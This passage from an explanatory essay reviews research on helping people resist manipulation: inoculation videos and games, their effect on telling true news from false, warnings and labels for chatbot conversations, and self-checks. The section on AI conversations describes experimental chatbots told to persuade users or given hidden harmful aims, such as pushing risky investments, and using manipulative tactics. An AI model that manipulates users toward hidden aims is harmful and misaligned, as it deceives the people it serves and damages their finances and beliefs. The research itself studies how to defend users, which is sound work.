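She is no better at telling manipulative messages from honest ones. Without any training, she could have caught 75% of the manipulative messages by lowering her threshold for calling a message manipulative, and she would have flagged about 34% of the honest ones.

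The course may have left her worse off, because most messages are probably honest. If 20 out of 200 messages are manipulative, before the course she would miss eight of them and wrongly flag 36 honest ones, making 44 mistakes. After it, she would miss five and wrongly flag 63, making 68. Catching three more manipulative messages could still justify wrongly flagging 27 more honest ones if the manipulative messages are scams that would empty her bank account, but not if the honest ones are advice from her doctor.

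Many people are already too suspicious of true news. In *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, Pfänder and Altay (2025) pooled studies of how people judge news and found that participants doubted true stories more than they believed false ones.

### Inoculation

The best-known training is inoculation, or prebunking, which shows people weakened examples of a manipulative technique before they meet it in real life. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* describes five short videos that Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) made about emotionally manipulative language, incoherent arguments, false choices between two options, scapegoating and personal attacks. In six randomised experiments with 6,464 people, the videos improved participants' ability to recognise these techniques and to tell trustworthy content from untrustworthy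 content. The researchers also ran the videos as YouTube adverts in a study of 22,632 people, and recognition of the techniques rose by about 5% on average.

Lu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, pooled 42 studies of inoculation. Only 12 measured how well people told credible information from false information, and the average improvement in those 12 was small, at 0.20 standard deviations.

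Some inoculations are games. In *Bad News*, the player spends about 15 minutes as a fake-news creator who wins followers with six techniques, including impersonation and conspiracy theories. *Go Viral!* is a five-minute version about COVID-19. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed the data from five papers on these games. It measured discrimination as the chance that a person rates a random true headline above a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Its measure of bias runs from −1 (calling everything true) to 1 (calling everything false). The table gives some of its results.

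| Group | Discrimination before and after | Bias before and after |
|---|---|---|
| *Bad News*, 2019 (13,564 people) | 0.88, 0.91 | −0.09, 0.04 |
| *Bad News*, 2020 (96 people) | 0.73, 0.75 | 0.07, 0.24 |
| No *Bad News*, 2020 (102 people) | 0.70, 0.71 | 0.03, 0.07 |
| *Go Viral!*, 2021 (151 people) | 0.86, 0.89 | 0.05, 0.21 |
| No *Go Viral!*, 2021 (235 people) | 0.84, 0.86 | 0.08, 0.11 |

The players mostly became more inclined to call any headline false. Those who played *Go Viral!* got better at telling true from false, but so did the comparison group, which played the puzzle game *Tetris*. The 2019 study is an exception, with a small gain among a very large number of players. But its true headlines came from major news events and the researchers made up the false ones, so many players probably knew the true stories already.

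Inoculation researchers have since replied with *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people. It found that both games and videos made people better at telling misinformation from reliable information without making them more suspicious overall. The psychologist Tom Stafford thinks this is strong evidence, but points out in *Helping people spot misinformation* that all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group. Pooling the experiments would not correct any flaw they shared, such as false headlines that were unrealistically easy to spot.

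Other analyses suggest that inoculation does not improve discrimination, the ability to tell true from false. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* pooled individual data from 30 experiments with 30,530 people and found that inoculation and media-literacy training made people more inclined to judge items false, but no better at discrimination. In *Re-examining the bad news game* (2025), Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham followed up an Indian study in which the game *Bad News* had seemed to improve discrimination by 0.45 SD. Everyone in that study saw one set of headlines before the game and another after it, so the improvement may have come from the second set being easier. When Seabrooke and colleagues swapped the sets for half of their 150 participants, discrimination barely changed, going from 0.73 before the game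 to 0.72 after it.

Any real gain from the games is therefore probably small. One reason may be that honest writers use some of the same techniques. Seabrooke and colleagues cite evidence that reputable newspapers covered COVID-19 in a highly polarised way, and polarisation is one of the game's six signs of fake news. People may also fail to use what they have learned. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, note that inoculated people recognise techniques when a researcher asks about them but may not look for them while scrolling.

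These studies also mostly test whether people can tell true news from false, which is a different skill from recognising manipulation. The seller who manipulates a customer by showing only the four favourable studies of a supplement would still count as a source of true news in such a test.

### Teaching techniques without teaching distrust

A course could try to prevent the extra suspicion by reminding people that a persuasive technique doesn't make a claim false. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) did this in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, while teaching people 13 groups of persuasion strategies that are common in false claims. In their experiment with 749 Americans, people who took the course rated true claims just as believable as untrained people did. The gap between their ratings of true and false claims was 0.23 points wider than untrained people's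 on a seven-point scale, which could be chance. On topics they found unfamiliar, it was 0.42 points wider, which is less likely to be chance, though the margin of error ran from almost nothing to 0.80.

The reminder may matter. Guo and colleagues also gave the strategies to AI models, and without the reminder, one of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated true claims as less believable but did not lower its ratings of false ones. They cite a similar result in people from Gordon Pennycook and colleagues (2024), who found that inoculation against emotional manipulation improved judgment only when combined with a prompt to think about accuracy.

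In the pooled analysis of 30 experiments, paying people for correct answers made them better at telling true news from false, without making them more sceptical of news overall. If that holds up, some people can already do this better than they usually bother to. But payment did not reduce anchoring, so effort does not correct every bias.

An older method is to show people that they have already fallen for something. In *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability* (2002), Brad Sagarin, Robert Cialdini and colleagues taught students to distinguish adverts featuring real experts from those featuring fake ones, such as a model dressed as a stockbroker. In their first experiment, the lesson made the fake authorities less persuasive and the real ones more persuasive. This is the pattern expected if students became better at telling the two apart, rather than more distrustful in general.

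In a later experiment, some students judged an advert with a fake expert. The researchers then had them look back at their answers and told them that if they had found the advert convincing, they had been fooled. These students resisted dishonest adverts more than those who received only instruction. The bias blind spot would explain this, since people who think only others are gullible have little reason to apply a lesson to themselves. But the experiment tested only students and one kind of advertising trick, and it is harder to show people that a true but selective argument has fooled them.

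### Warnings and labels for AI conversations

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a much shorter lesson. Their 3,208 American participants discussed politics with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Beforehand, some read a paragraph explaining that AI models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue.

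The researchers report that warnings reduced the change in people's opinions by 48%, which is an average of the percentage reductions for different topics and versions of the experiment. When they averaged the reductions in points instead, the warnings reduced the change by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. People without a warning had moved by 8.4 points, so the reduction looks closer to a quarter than a half. In the second study, telling people which side the chatbot would take, in addition to warning them, made no detectable difference.

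Warnings have worked less well against anchors, perhaps because people find it harder to discount a number than an argument from a suspect source.

Trust in generative AI fell by less than one point out of 100, which could be chance. But this doesn't show that people still accepted accurate messages, because every chatbot in the experiments was trying to persuade. Some argued from facts, and Orchinik and Rand accept that there were reasonable arguments on both sides, so the warned participants may have resisted good arguments as much as bad ones.

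In *Just the Facts* (2026), a chatbot used facts to argue people out of conspiracy theories. When the researchers told participants that the chatbot would try to persuade them, their belief in the theories still fell by 9.1 points. That drop was an estimated 1.8 points smaller than without the announcement. The difference could be chance, but given the margin of error, it could also be as large as about six points. Telling people that a chatbot will argue for something is also milder than warning them that it may be biased. To find out whether a warning helps people tell manipulation from honest persuasion, researchers would have to give the same warning to people talking to honest and manipulative chatbots.

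Labels can be more specific than a general warning. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 Americans ask for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as steering someone who asked about money towards risky investments. About half of them saw a notice after the third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, tags marked each reply that used a manipulative tactic. Clicking on a reply highlighted the relevant phrase, named the tactic and explained what hidden aim it might serve.

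People who didn't see the labels moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale, compared with 3.3 points for people who did. Those who saw the labels also thought the advice was more biased and the chatbot less well-intentioned.

No group talked to an honest chatbot, so this experiment resembles the training study with only manipulative messages. We can't tell whether a mistaken label on good advice would have made people ignore it just as effectively. There are some signs of wider distrust. By the end of the study, after the researchers had revealed the hidden aim to everyone, trust in AI assistants had fallen in both groups. The belief that assistants have their users' best interests in mind fell further among people who had seen the labels.

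The labels were also unusually accurate, because they came from the chatbot's own plan for each reply. An outside company would have to infer the tactics from the text. When Smith and colleagues tried to do so for 100 replies, the two people labelling them agreed only moderately, and an AI classifier's agreement with them was between 0.01 and 0.11, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Even accurate labels would not show how much influence a reply had, since the tactic detectors that Shen and colleagues tested barely tracked changes of opinion.

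### Checks a person can do alone

Most people have no labels to rely on, but they can check a message themselves. One way is to restate a claim in the opposite frame, such as changing "90% survive" to "10% die". Druckman's experiments support this indirectly. Framing effects shrank when people saw both versions, but the researchers supplied the second version instead of having participants come up with it.

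People can also ask themselves whether they would judge a piece of evidence the same way if it supported the other side. Asking a specific question like this seems to work better than resolving to be objective. In a 1984 study, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty research on both sides of the issue. Participants told to be fair and unbiased still favoured the research they agreed with, but those told to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way had its results gone the other way did not.

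There is some evidence that asking what a persuader left out also helps. When Brenner, Koehler and Tversky showed people one side of a legal dispute, having them rate the strength of the other side's case reduced their bias but didn't remove it. A chatbot user can ask for the other side, but in the experiment with labels, people asked for it in only 5.5% of their messages. Those who more often asked for the other side, demanded specifics or refused a suggestion moved slightly less towards the chatbot's position, but the link disappeared under a different statistical test. A manipulative chatbot may give a weak version of the other side, so it is safer to ask someone else.

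The equivalent check for a judgment about yourself is to consult a record or a third party. Paula could keep a diary of when the gaslights dim, or ask a visitor whether they see it too. In the earlier calculation, returning to her own evidence protected part of her confidence, but no experiment seems to have tested this against gaslighting or flattery. People in the choice-blindness studies trusted a falsified record of their own answers, so the suspected manipulator must not be able to alter the record. The third party has to be willing to say something unwelcome, which friends often are not.

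Waiting before deciding should help most against pressure and false urgency, which depend on a quick answer. Some influence also fades with time. For example, most of the effect of the debates with AI had faded after several months. But there is little direct evidence that choosing to wait protects people from manipulation. Waiting can also make a claim from an unreliable source more convincing, because of the sleeper effect, so it would be sensible to write down the source first.

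### Refusing to follow an argument

A person can also decline to be moved by an argument she can't find a flaw in. Scott Alexander defends this in his essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. He read Immanuel Velikovsky's eccentric rewriting of ancient history and found it convincing, then found the rebuttals just as convincing, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in this field, so finding an argument convincing was no evidence that it was right. He decided to stick with what most historians believe.

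His *d*′ for ancient history was close to zero, meaning he could barely tell true theories from false ones. Suppose you think there is a 5% chance that historians are wrong about some date, and a clever writer could produce an argument you can't answer for 95% of true theories and 90% of false ones. Hearing such an argument should raise your estimate only to 5.3% (0.05 × 0.95 / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.90)). The same reasoning applies to a chatbot that can argue almost equally well for either side, if you don't know its instructions.

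If you ignore new arguments, you will also ignore good ones, and if everyone did this all the time, no correct new idea could spread. Alexander limits the policy mainly to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and still trusts his own reasoning elsewhere. The policy also depends on having a reliable belief to fall back on, and historians' consensus about ancient Egypt is a reasonable one. But if Gregory has already convinced Paula that she imagines things, refusing to listen to new arguments will only keep her convinced.
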